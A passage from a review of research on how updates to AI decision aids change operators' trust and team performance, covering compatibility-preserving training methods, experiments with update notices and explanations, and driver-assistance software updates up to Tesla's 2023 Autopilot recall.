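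These findings seem to conflict with Holland and Neyedli's, in which people kept trusting an aid whose reliability had declined to chance. The difference may be that five confident errors in a row are harder to miss than a few extra errors in every 50 cases, which are easy to put down to bad luck. Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants had also seen only ten normal questions before the errors began, so they had little reason to hold on to a good first impression. An update that adds a few errors per hundred cases is more like the gradual decline in Holland and Neyedli's study, so the greater danger is probably that operators will continue to trust the aid too much.

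### Does trust stay with one component?

An update often changes only one component of a system. Ideally, operators would then adjust their trust in only that component, which researchers call component-specific trust. Under system-wide trust, experience with one component affects trust in the others.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants appeared to combine their experience of both into one reliability value for the whole system. The unreliable aid made up half of that system, but *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments that found the same effect with four gauges and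 with eight, only one of which had an unreliable aid. Distrust spread more after false alarms than after missed faults.

Rice and colleagues then tested the idea with imaginary failures. They asked 94 people to picture a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and 120 people to picture a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. People who imagined a failure also reported less trust in the other devices on board than people who imagined an uneventful trip. The devices they rated included the aircraft's autopilot and landing gear and the car's antilock brakes. These surveys are weaker evidence than the gauge experiments because they recorded what people said about a failure they had never experienced.

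Dhuliawala and colleagues found that distrust of an aid on one task can also spread to its other tasks. They mixed trivia and mathematics questions and had the aid give confident wrong answers in only one subject. Stakes fell by an estimated 0.94 cents in that subject and 0.53 cents in the other, where the aid had not become worse. Similarly, an operator who sees a cluster of new errors on one kind of input after an update could start checking other kinds that the update did not affect.

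Other experiments suggest that trust can be specific to one component of a system. In John Lee and Neville Moray's work from the early 1990s, people supervised a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Their trust in that subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, changed the reliability of one component partway through an experiment, much as an update might. In a simulated house, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through voice assistants. The automation was perfect for 12 rounds. For the next 48, it was right only 60% of the time in the living room and stayed perfect in the other rooms.

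Half the students heard one voice for the whole house, and half heard a different voice for each room. With four voices, average trust in the living room automation fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale, and trust in the other rooms did not change significantly. With one voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from around 46 to between 63 and 68. Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as system-wide trust, since one component's failures changed opinions of the rest. But 46 was a low score for automation that had made no errors, so the rise could equally mean that the failures made students appreciate the rooms that worked.

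The students distinguished between the rooms more in their behaviour than in their ratings. They used the living room automation less and the other rooms' automation more, and the number of voices made no significant difference. They had plenty of help in telling the rooms apart, since the assistant announced when it had failed and in which room. They also worked at their own pace and could easily do the task by hand.

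Those conditions partly explain why the results differ. Lopez and colleagues note that studies finding system-wide trust often imposed time limits, a difficult main task or a second task, which leaves people little chance to judge each component separately. Most also gave novices less than an hour with the system. Only three of the studies they reviewed ran over several days, and those three were among the few to find component-specific trust. Long-serving operators may therefore be better than students at judging an aid's functions separately, particularly if they can see which one failed. But years of service do not guarantee this, as the Army's confidence in Patriot after the Scud engagements illustrates.

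Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which varying the drones' colours, shapes and sizes did not prevent system-wide trust. In another experiment, feedback on each component helped people tell them apart, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

People also vary in how they judge automated teammates. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chung and Yang in which some participants judged each teammate on its own record. For others, their view of one teammate shifted their view of another, more commonly in the same direction than in the opposite one. An average across a crew could hide all three patterns.

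### Students, short sessions and random errors

These experiments show how trust can go wrong after an unannounced change, but not how often this happens among trained crews. Nearly all the participants were students or online workers. Dhuliawala and colleagues' sessions lasted 6.7 minutes on average, so a loss of trust that persisted to the end of a session was observed for only a few minutes. An operator with years of experience may have firmer expectations, more at stake and colleagues to discuss the aid with, and the combined effect of these differences is hard to predict.

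The experiments also left out much of what a real update does, because apart from the studies that separated rooms or subjects, they mainly changed how often the aid was wrong. In Hutchinson's experiments, the aid's errors were unrelated to the vessels' features, so students could learn how much to trust it overall but not which vessels to check. If an update moved an aid's errors to different cases without changing their number, both learners in the numerical example would correctly go on estimating 90%.

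## A more accurate update that made teams perform worse

An update usually changes where an aid fails as well as how often. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested both changes at once by giving people a more accurate aid halfway through a game. When the update introduced new errors, the human-AI teams that received it scored lower than teams that kept the less accurate version.

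### The assembly-line experiment

Participants played the assembly-line game from the first section with an aid called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and checking earned nothing. The software chose each object's correct label at random, so players could improve only by learning when to believe Marvin.

Marvin was 80% accurate at first. At that accuracy, players who accepted every recommendation would earn nothing on average, so they had to work out the rule behind Marvin's errors. The rule combined two visible features. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every object that was both blue and square.

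Each game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The update moved the errors differently in three groups.

| Group | Marvin's errors after the update |
|---|---|
| Same error boundary | On the same kind of object as before, but less often |
| Compatible | On only some of the old kind, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares |
| Incompatible | On a kind defined by three features that included objects Marvin used to get right |

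Players with the compatible update scored higher than players who had no update, and players with the incompatible update scored lower. Scores in the incompatible group dropped after round 75, then levelled off as players learned the new rule. The workshop paper by Bansal and colleagues presents these results as curves of team score over time, without group sizes or numerical effects.

The payoffs help explain the drop. Suppose a player has learned the original rule perfectly and all of Marvin's errors after the incompatible update are new.

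| Player's behaviour | Cents earned per 100 objects |
|---|---|
| Before the update, checks the right 20 objects | 320 |
| After the compatible update, keeps the old habits | 320 |
| After the incompatible update, keeps the old habits | 20 |
| After either update, accepts everything | 100 |
| After either update, has learned the new rule | 340 |

After the incompatible update, this experienced player would earn less than someone who had learned nothing and accepted every recommendation. The better aid can add at most 20 cents per 100 objects. A single new error on an object the player no longer checks cancels that gain, because the player loses 16 cents instead of earning 4.

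The length of the game matters too. In this worst case, a player loses 3 cents per object until they learn the new rule and gains only 0.2 cents per object afterwards. With 75 rounds left, they would have to learn the rule within four rounds to come out ahead. A hospital or a radar crew might use the new version for years, which would give them more time to make up the early losses. The result is therefore strong evidence that an incompatible update can cause immediate harm, but weaker evidence about its long-run effect.

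### A better model behind a photo search

Real tasks are messier than the game, and their users bring their own skills. *What Lies Beneath* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) studied model updates on Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website that helps people identify soldiers in old photographs. Face recognition software returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user decides which ones show the same person. The study compared a Microsoft model from 2017 with its 2021 successor. In its benchmark, the newer model found 76% of the correct matches and the older one 54%. The newer model also returned fewer results, about 20 per search instead of 378.

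In an online experiment, 252 people each carried out eight searches on a copy of the site. For each search, the software picked one of the two models at random and did not tell participants which. When asked whether the model had changed since the previous search, participants were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. They still rated the newer model as more accurate. They also identified 63% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56% for the older model, and made false matches about equally often with both.

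The better model may have improved the team's performance a good deal, although Mohanty and colleagues conclude that it barely did. Their percentages count only the matches that the model showed the participant. If people found 56% of the 54% of correct matches that the old model retrieved, they found about 30% of all correct matches. For the new model, the equivalent figure is 63% of 76%, or about 48%. These are rough estimates because they multiply averages.

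The experiment does not contradict the assembly-line result, because its participants switched between models at random and had little time to form habits that a new version could disrupt.

In a second study, ten active users of the site, who already knew the old model, could switch between the two models for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for 19. One user found a face that the old model had ranked second and the new model did not return.

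The users had conflicting theories about the models. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another trusted the old one to use a wider range of features. One thought the old model was slower, although retrieval times were identical. Experience with one version evidently did not give these users a shared or reliable idea of what had changed. But the study recorded their preferences, not their accuracy, and they could always consult both models, so it does not show whether old habits would have caused mistakes after an unannounced replacement.

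### How to measure compatibility

Bansal and colleagues borrow the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes a new version that still works with older programs. They define two forms of compatibility for an aid's users:

- An update is locally compatible with one user's mental model if the new version is right on every input where the user trusted the aid and the old version was right.
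- An update is globally compatible if the new version is right on every input that the old version got right, whether or not anyone trusted it there.

A globally compatible update is safe for every user's habits. A locally compatible one may add errors, but only on inputs that this user already checks. Developers rarely know each user's mental model, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes to global compatibility:

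compatibility score = inputs that both versions get right / inputs that the old version got right

For the 1,000 night and day images in the first section, the score is 860/900, or about 0.96. This is little reassurance, because the score could not have been much lower. Version 2 makes only 60 errors in total, so even if all of them were on images that version 1 got right, the score would be 840/900, or about 0.93. The lowest possible score rises as the new version becomes more accurate.

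Yan and colleagues account for this by dividing the number of new errors by the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. Version 2 is wrong on 6% of all images, so if the errors were unrelated, it would misclassify about 54 of the 900 images that version 1 got right. It actually misclassifies 40, or 74% of 54. When Yan and colleagues trained the same small image classifier twice, the figure was only 30%. By that standard, the update in the example is rather incompatible, despite its score of 0.96.

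The score also counts every input equally, so it does not show whether new errors are clustered. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor using an aid that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate, but its errors are on elderly patients.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are elderly, the old version was right about all 100, and all 20 of the new version's errors involve elderly patients. The compatibility score is 930/950, or 0.98, yet the aid is now wrong about one elderly patient in five, and the doctor doesn't check any of those patients. For elderly patients alone, the score is 80/100, or 0.80. Developers can find such a cluster before release by calculating a separate score for each group that users treat differently.

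Some aids rank cases instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, as when a hospital orders patients by their risk of dying. The compatibility score then depends on where the developer draws the line between high and low risk. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles and Denton, 2023) therefore proposes a version based on the ranking itself. On hospital mortality data, selecting and training models with this version in mind raised the new score by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) without reducing the models' ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

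### Training against new errors

To test how compatible ordinary retraining is, Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. They repeated this 500 times for each of three tasks: predicting whether a convicted person would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. They measured performance as the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case, such as a patient who died, above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

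| Type of classifier | Task | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Credit | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| | Mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| | Credit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| | Mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

All six updates improved performance, but each new version was wrong on at least 24% of the cases the old version had gotten right. The highest figure was 60%.

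These updates were unusually drastic, since few organisations would field an aid trained on 200 examples. An update that scores 0.40 keeps only 40% of the old version's correct answers, so it can be more accurate overall only if the old version was right on less than 62.5% of cases. A mature aid should lose a smaller share of its correct answers when its developers retrain it.

Bansal and colleagues' remedy is to add a term called dissonance to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

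new loss = usual loss + λ × dissonance

For each example, dissonance equals the usual loss if the old version was right and zero if it was wrong. The total loss is the usual loss plus λ times the dissonance, so a larger λ makes compatibility matter more. If the new model gives the correct label a probability of 60%, the usual loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. When λ is 1, the total loss is 1.02 if the old version got that example right and 0.51 if it did not. Training therefore gives more weight to keeping the old version's correct answers.

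Bansal and colleagues also tried two variants that reward the new model for matching the old model's probabilities. Imitation rewards this on every example, so it also encourages the new model to copy the old one's errors. Strict imitation rewards it only on examples the old model got right. Both variants gave a worse trade-off than the original term on all three tasks, which the researchers attribute to the old model's inaccuracy and unreliable confidence.

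Raising λ improves compatibility but eventually makes the new model less accurate. Developers could at first gain a fair amount of compatibility with little loss of performance, but further gains required larger losses. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) recommends that developers plot the whole trade-off curve before choosing a model. If compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, they will need to explain to users how the model has changed.

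One way to lose less accuracy when keeping an update compatible is to protect only the answers that a particular user depends on. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gave extra weight to examples from one user's own history. One test involved predicting whether each of ten students would answer a question correctly at the first attempt. Personalisation improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by more than 300% for one student but made it slightly worse for three others. It tended to help most when a student's history differed from the rest of the data. These results came from simulations, and nobody worked with the resulting aids. Personalisation might also cause problems in a military unit, because an operator who moved to another crew could face an aid tuned to someone else's habits.

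### New errors in image classifiers

Yan and colleagues tested the same dissonance formula on much larger models, with disappointing results. Retraining an image classifier without the formula produced new errors on 6.44% of test images, and the formula reduced this only to 5.72%. On a second collection, of plant and animal photographs, the formula raised new errors from 7.77% to 11.07%. They found it hard to set a weight high enough to preserve the old correct answers without making the model memorise its training images.

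Yan and colleagues' own method, focal distillation, rewards the new model for giving scores close to the old model's on every image, with six times the weight on images that the old model got right. It cut new errors on the first collection to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. The weight needs care here too, because raising the extra weight on the old model's correct answers from 5 to 20 increased new errors to 6.94%, more than with no treatment.

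Imitating the old model worked well for Yan and colleagues but poorly for Bansal and colleagues, probably in large part because the old models differed in quality. Yan and colleagues' old classifier had the same design and training data as the new one, so its scores were worth copying. Bansal and colleagues' old classifier had learned from only 200 examples.

Averaging the outputs of several models reduced new errors further. With 16 networks in each version, new errors occurred on only 1.70% of images, and the overall error rate fell to 26%. But running 16 networks takes about 16 times as much computing as running one, which rules it out for many uses.

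Neither method removes all new errors, and an enemy can cause more by deliberately altering inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that make a model vulnerable to such alterations on inputs where the old version resisted them.

### New errors in language models

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in language models. They trained two generations of Meta's Llama model on a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, and the newer model got 10.27% of all questions wrong that the older one had answered correctly, which gives a compatibility score of about 0.86.

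Their method trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that tailors a language model to one task. At each step, the adapter learns from the new model if its own prediction is correct and from the old model if it is not. This cut new errors in the Llama update by about 40%. Accuracy also rose, to 79.53%, so improving compatibility does not always reduce accuracy. The gain may have come from the adapter combining what it learned from both models.

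The adapter worked much less well when the old model was poor. Phi 1, a small Microsoft model, solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its successor solved 30.0%. The adapter lowered the successor's result to 27.0% and prevented only 2% of the new errors. Echterhoff and colleagues question whether anyone should want compatibility with such a weak model.

They also argue for keeping some errors the same. If both versions are wrong about an input but give different answers, the compatibility score does not change, yet a user may have learned to cope with the old error. For instance, an analyst might know that something the aid labels a bus at night is usually a fuel truck. If the new version labels the truck a crane, the label is no more wrong than before, but the analyst's correction no longer works.

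Sheng and Lu made the newest broad measurements in 2026, when they tested five updates within families of open language models. The table gives the lowest and highest compatibility scores on each test.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge, multiple choice | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| School mathematics | 0.76 | 0.97 |
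| Harder mathematics | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Programming, first set | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Programming, second set | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Overall accuracy rose in all but one of these 30 comparisons. The lowest scores partly reflect weak old models. On the science questions, the models did little better than chance, so some of the correct answers lost after updates were probably lucky guesses. The score of 0.45 comes from an update whose old model had solved only 449 of 5,000 problems. The highest score, 0.97, comes from an update whose old model had solved 1,196 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and even there 31 correct answers became wrong. The models were small and came out between 2023 and 2025, so these figures may not hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026.

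Another approach is to keep the old model running and use it for some inputs. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of inputs that looked riskiest back to the old version. When they judged risk by comparing the two versions, this prevented 27% to 31% of new errors in three tests, but it clearly raised overall accuracy in only one. The old version also gets some inputs wrong that the new version would have got right. The method may do worse in service than in these tests, because Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals after seeing the results.

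Developers can also set a limit on new errors instead of choosing a weight for them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this for models that learn to decline questions they cannot answer, limiting how many correct answers they may lose.

New errors in one component do not always reach the user. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines upgrades to a search component that finds passages for a language model. When the upgraded search missed useful passages that the old one had found, the model's answer changed from right to wrong for only 15% to 21% of the affected questions. In most of the other cases, the model had already been answering wrongly. A compatibility score for one component can overstate the harm to the whole system, so developers should also test the final output that operators see.

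### Whether compatibility is worth its cost

Critics of compatible training can fairly object that it holds back a better aid to protect habits formed on a worse one. Yan and colleagues' results allow an estimate of what operators give up. An updated classifier's errors are either new or repeated from the old version. The table shows how focal distillation changed each type, as a share of all test images. The last column assumes that the operator misses every new error, and gives the share of old errors they must catch for the version trained with focal distillation to leave fewer errors in the team's work than the version trained without it.

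| Update | New errors | Errors shared with the old version | Share the operator must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 6.44% → 2.35% | 23.85% → 28.12% | 4% |
| Larger network | 4.89% → 2.92% | 20.96% → 23.61% | 26% |
| Twice the images per category | 3.98% → 2.85% | 19.67% → 21.92% | 50% |
| Twice as many categories | 8.05% → 7.37% | 15.60% → 17.74% | 68% |

In every case, the treatment prevented some new errors but left a larger number of old ones in place. This is a good trade for an operator who knows the old errors well, especially if the update brings little improvement anyway, but a bad one for an operator who never learned where the old version failed. When the new version had twice as many categories to learn, focal distillation prevented few new errors and left about three old ones in place for each one it prevented.

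The objection is therefore strongest when many operators are new. Patriot crews, for example, often changed roles before they became proficient, and a soldier who has never used the old version gains nothing from an update that preserves that version's behaviour. The objection is also strong when the old aid was poor, or when operators will use the new one long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of learning it.

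The case for retraining users is weaker when updates are frequent, because operators then have to keep relearning the aid. Bansal and colleagues doubt that experts would accept repeated retraining, and note that a model's changes often can't be summarised in a form people can understand. They still see compatible training as a complement to retraining users, since an update with fewer new errors leaves less to explain.

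Compatible training also requires access to the old model, which may be hard to obtain after a change of supplier. The dissonance term requires a record of which training examples the old version got right. Focal distillation requires the old version's scores for each category. Echterhoff and colleagues did not test their adapter on models with different vocabularies. A new supplier that can see only the old aid's final answers could still use the dissonance term, but that method performed poorly in Yan and colleagues' tests.

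## What people do when told that the model was updated

Compatible training cannot remove every new error, so operators still need to hear about updates. The simplest notice is a bare statement that the aid has changed. It doesn't help operators find the new errors, but it can change what they expect of the aid. Research summarised in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) suggests that trust depends on people's expectations as well as the outcomes they observe. In several experiments, people who heard about an update seem to have assumed that it was an improvement.

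### A message that raised trust

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested messages that an AI aid could give people after a run of mistakes. A simulated AI helped 150 online participants identify shapes and another 150 identify animals. Half the pictures showed familiar things, such as a triangle or a horse. The rest showed things participants were unlikely to know, such as a markhor (a wild goat) or an invented shape called a "pyrangle".

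Participants saw the AI's answer to each picture and judged whether it was right, but never learned the correct answer. Their judgments were correct for 99.7% of familiar shapes and 90.4% of familiar animals. On unfamiliar pictures, they did no better than guessing.

The experiment had three rounds of ten pictures each. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first and third rounds and 20% of the time in the second. After each round, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7. After the second round, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals.

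Before the third round, four of the five groups in each task saw a message written in the AI's voice, and the fifth saw no message. Accuracy in the third round was the same for everyone, so the messages probably caused any consistent difference in trust between the groups. The table compares trust after the third round in each group that saw a message with trust in the group that didn't. The figures are derived from the differences between messages that Pareek and colleagues report, which adjust for each participant's earlier trust.

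| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Denied making mistakes | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Promised to do better | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Apologised | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Said that the model had just been updated | +0.7 | +0.7 |

The update message raised trust clearly more than the promise, the denial or no message at all. It raised trust by about as much as the fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% had lowered it. Participants who saw the message ended up trusting the AI more, on average, than participants had after the first round, when the AI was just as accurate.

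The message linked the AI's performance to its machine learning model, mentioned the update and expressed the hope that the participant could trust the AI again. It did not claim that the new model was better, but some participants assumed it was. One wrote, "I trusted it almost completely again after it informed me of technical improvements." Pareek and colleagues suggest that the message also let people attribute the earlier mistakes to a faulty model that was now gone. A promise gave them no such explanation, and some participants thought a machine could not make a promise sincerely.

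In this experiment the AI had improved since the second round, so more trust was reasonable. But the same message would also have been true if the new model had been worse. In the first section's example of night and day images, a bare notice of an update could lead the operator to stop checking altogether. The team's errors would then rise from 40 to 60, even though the notice was true and the aid had become more accurate overall.

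The result may not carry over directly to operators in service. The participants had just watched the AI fail, so there was trust to win back, whereas operators who are happy with the old version might find an update notice unsettling. The update message also came with a six-second pause to make the update seem real. All the messages asked for trust, so that request doesn't explain why the update message worked better than the others, but it could explain part of the difference from seeing no message.

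A larger gap is that Pareek and colleagues do not report how often each group accepted the AI's answers after its message. The experiment therefore shows that the notice raised stated trust, but not whether it led people to accept more wrong answers. Across all groups, the odds of accepting an answer about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if the AI had just been right about a familiar one. Using an aid's performance on familiar cases to judge its answers on unfamiliar ones is sensible if it is about equally good at both. After an update, this could mislead operators, because the new version might do better on cases they can judge for themselves and worse on cases they can't.

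### New explanations for the same advice

Some aids display reasons for their advice, and an update can change these reasons even when the advice stays the same. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, isolated the effect of such changes in three experiments with online workers. In the first, 361 participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. In the other two, 394 and 412 participants predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan, where they could use common sense.

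For each case, the AI made a yes-or-no prediction and highlighted the two features that contributed most to it. For instance, it might predict that a mushroom was poisonous and highlight its smooth cap and closely spaced gills. After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update, gave participants a questionnaire and had them wait ten seconds before another 15 cases. Participants never learned whether any prediction was right.

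Wang and Yin retrained the model in three ways, then chose cases on which all the versions made the same prediction, so that only the highlighted features differed. One group saw the two features that the old model would have highlighted, another usually saw one of them, and the last usually saw neither.

For the loan experiments, the researchers first surveyed 184 people about which features seemed relevant. Respondents considered income, credit score and loan size relevant, but not the applicant's state or the month of the loan. In one experiment, the old model highlighted irrelevant features and the update replaced some or all of them with relevant ones. In the other, the update replaced relevant features with irrelevant ones.

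Participants generally noticed when the explanations changed, but in the second loan experiment only those who had understood the old model well noticed reliably. The table compares the group whose explanations changed most with the group whose explanations stayed the same. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Stated trust | Satisfaction | Adoption of advice |
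|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Loans, explanations became more sensible | +0.27 (0.00 to 0.53) | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | No reliable effect |
| Loans, explanations became less sensible | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) | No reliable effect |

In the loan experiments, the effect on satisfaction was clear, but the intervals for the effect on trust just included zero. Both effects were larger among the participants who had correctly answered three questions about how the old model worked. These participants' stated trust rose by 0.52 standard deviations when the explanations became more sensible and fell by 0.52 when they became less so. Only 27% to 29% of participants in each experiment answered all three questions correctly. Experienced operators are probably more like this minority than like the other participants,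 so a change in explanations might affect their stated trust more than the overall averages suggest.

Participants in this minority who thought the explanations had changed more also tended to think the new model was more accurate, even though the groups with changed and unchanged explanations had received identical predictions. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect an updated model to be better and judge how much better it is by how much it has visibly changed.

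These experiments show that people can draw conclusions about accuracy from changes that had no effect on the advice. Because all the participants heard about the update, the experiments cannot isolate the effect of the announcement.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

In the loan experiments, participants' attitudes changed without a measurable change in how often they followed the AI. One likely reason is that the AI's predictions stayed the same. Wang and Yin made the changes in explanations unusually obvious, so they argue that subtler ones are also unlikely to affect reliance. That is plausible for an update that changes only explanations, but most updates to an aid's model also change some of its answers.

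Attitudes and reliance were somewhat related, however. Among loan participants who had understood the old model, those who thought the new explanations fitted their own knowledge better tended to follow more advice. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a stronger or longer-lasting change in attitudes could eventually affect what people do.

Wang and Yin measured reliance by how often a participant's final answer matched the AI's, but two independent judges will often agree by chance. Suppose an operator working alone and an aid are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of cases even if the operator ignores the aid, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If an update raises the aid's accuracy to 90%, agreement rises to 74% with no change in reliance.

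This problem does not undermine the comparison between Wang and Yin's groups, because the groups saw the same cases and predictions. Wang and Yin also checked a stricter measure, how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Changes in reliance after the update were fairly closely correlated across the two measures (0.63 to 0.69). But a comparison of operators before and after a real update needs the stricter measure, or a record of which outputs operators check, because a more accurate aid could otherwise make operators look more reliant than they are.

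Questionnaires given after an update are easy to misread. Stated trust might rise only because the update was announced, or fall because the new explanations look strange to operators who still accept the same advice. Records of behaviour also have limits. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of people's conversations with language models show what users say next but little about their private beliefs or later decisions.

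In Hutchinson's experiments, participants estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right. This estimate would be even more useful if operators made it for each kind of case, because their answers could then be compared with test results and with their own record of checking. If an operator expects 95% accuracy on snow scenes but the new version achieves 60%, a trainer can correct that specific false belief.

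### Version labels and replaced language models

There is less evidence on version labels than on update messages. The closest evidence comes from photo search studies by Mohanty and colleagues. In their online experiment, participants thought the model had changed in 57% of the comparisons where it had and in 62% of those where it hadn't.

Believing that the model had changed made little difference to what people did. Those who believed it scrolled through about two more results, but did not closely examine significantly more of them or spend longer searching. An official notice might have a stronger effect than a suspicion prompted by a researcher's question.

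In the second study, the ten active users of the photo site knew which results came from the "new model", and most preferred it. The label may have contributed to this preference, but participants in the online experiment, who saw no labels, also rated the new model as more accurate. To isolate the label's effect, researchers would have to put the "new" label on the old model for some users.

Much of what is known about how people react to replaced language models comes from users' complaints. Mohanty and colleagues mention a backlash after updates changed how the companion chatbot Replika behaved in conversation, and cite Reddit discussions about apparent changes in the suggestions of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Such complaints can alert a developer to a problem, but the photo search results are a reason not to treat them as proof that a model has changed.

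Mohanty and colleagues cite research showing that many people turn off automatic software updates after one causes trouble, such as slower performance. Military operators who have been through a bad update may therefore be more suspicious of an update notice than the participants in Pareek and colleagues' experiment, who had worked with the AI on only 20 pictures.

### Announced updates that made things worse

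In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the AI improved after people were told it had been updated, while Wang and Yin kept the advice the same. In two other experiments, performance sometimes got worse after the announced updates.

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 online workers three rounds of 30 images in which a simulated system had tried to draw boxes around human faces. Some participants corrected the boxes. The researchers told them the system would use their corrections to update itself between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time. The others only marked each image as right or wrong and heard nothing about updates.

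In reality, the corrections had no effect. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

In Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment, participants who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who did not, whether or not it improved. The researchers had expected the opposite when it improved. The result also seems to conflict with the effect of the update message in Pareek and colleagues' experiment. A plausible explanation is that people remember an error better when they correct it by hand. But the participants who made corrections were also the ones who heard about updates, so Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effect of correcting from the effect of hearing about updates.

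*Assessing Policy Updates* reports an experiment in which 280 participants corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and tried to avoid lava. After each of five rounds, the software selected a new version that best matched the corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that a new version could still perform worse overall.

Three groups watched the old and new versions side by side before choosing between them. One group watched both versions on the board where they had just made corrections. Even after a warning and this demonstration, they rejected only 42% of the updates that made the model worse overall. Another group watched both versions on a board chosen to show the largest difference in score, and they rejected 73% of these harmful updates.

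The two groups gave their demonstrations similar average satisfaction ratings, 4.98 and 4.90. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have shown the large difference in how well people recognised a bad update.

A fourth group received only a text notice of each update, and the new version took over automatically. Of these updates, 65% improved the agent's average performance across a range of boards. This group's final agents scored 8.1 points on average, compared with 9.8 in the group that saw the largest differences. Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play the next round, with a cash bonus at stake. The notice-only group was not clearly less willing to let its weaker agents play, although the data don't rule out a moderate difference.

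The notice-only group could not reject updates, so the experiment does not show whether a bare notice makes people more likely to accept a harmful update. A test would need to give some people a bare notice and others no notice before the same harmful update, then record which outputs each group checked. None of the experiments described here did this. The risk that a bare notice will cause overtrust is therefore inferred from the rise in stated trust that Pareek and colleagues found, and the size of that risk among trained operators is unknown.

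## Driver assistance updated over the air

Cars are probably the largest group of aids that change after their users have gained experience with them. Many now have driver assistance, which may steer within a lane, keep a distance from the car ahead or brake in an emergency while the driver remains responsible. Manufacturers can change these functions remotely with over-the-air software updates, so a familiar car can steer or brake differently from one day to the next.

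Drivers often learn about an update from the written notes that come with it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that drivers don't have to pass an exam or earn a certificate before they drive the updated car. The paper cites research in which drivers without prior training came to misuse or misunderstand driver assistance after only a few encounters. It also cites a study in which people who first used a more capable system based their trust on it, then carried that trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Drivers could similarly carry their trust from one version of a product to the next, even if the update makes it worse at something.

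### What Tesla told drivers about a recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic with a steering feature called Autosteer. The driver must supervise both at all times. Some drivers did not, including Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who admitted after testing Autopilot in 2016 that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

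The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Tesla's Autopilot and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* concluded that, in certain circumstances, Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and delivered the remedy as an over-the-air update.

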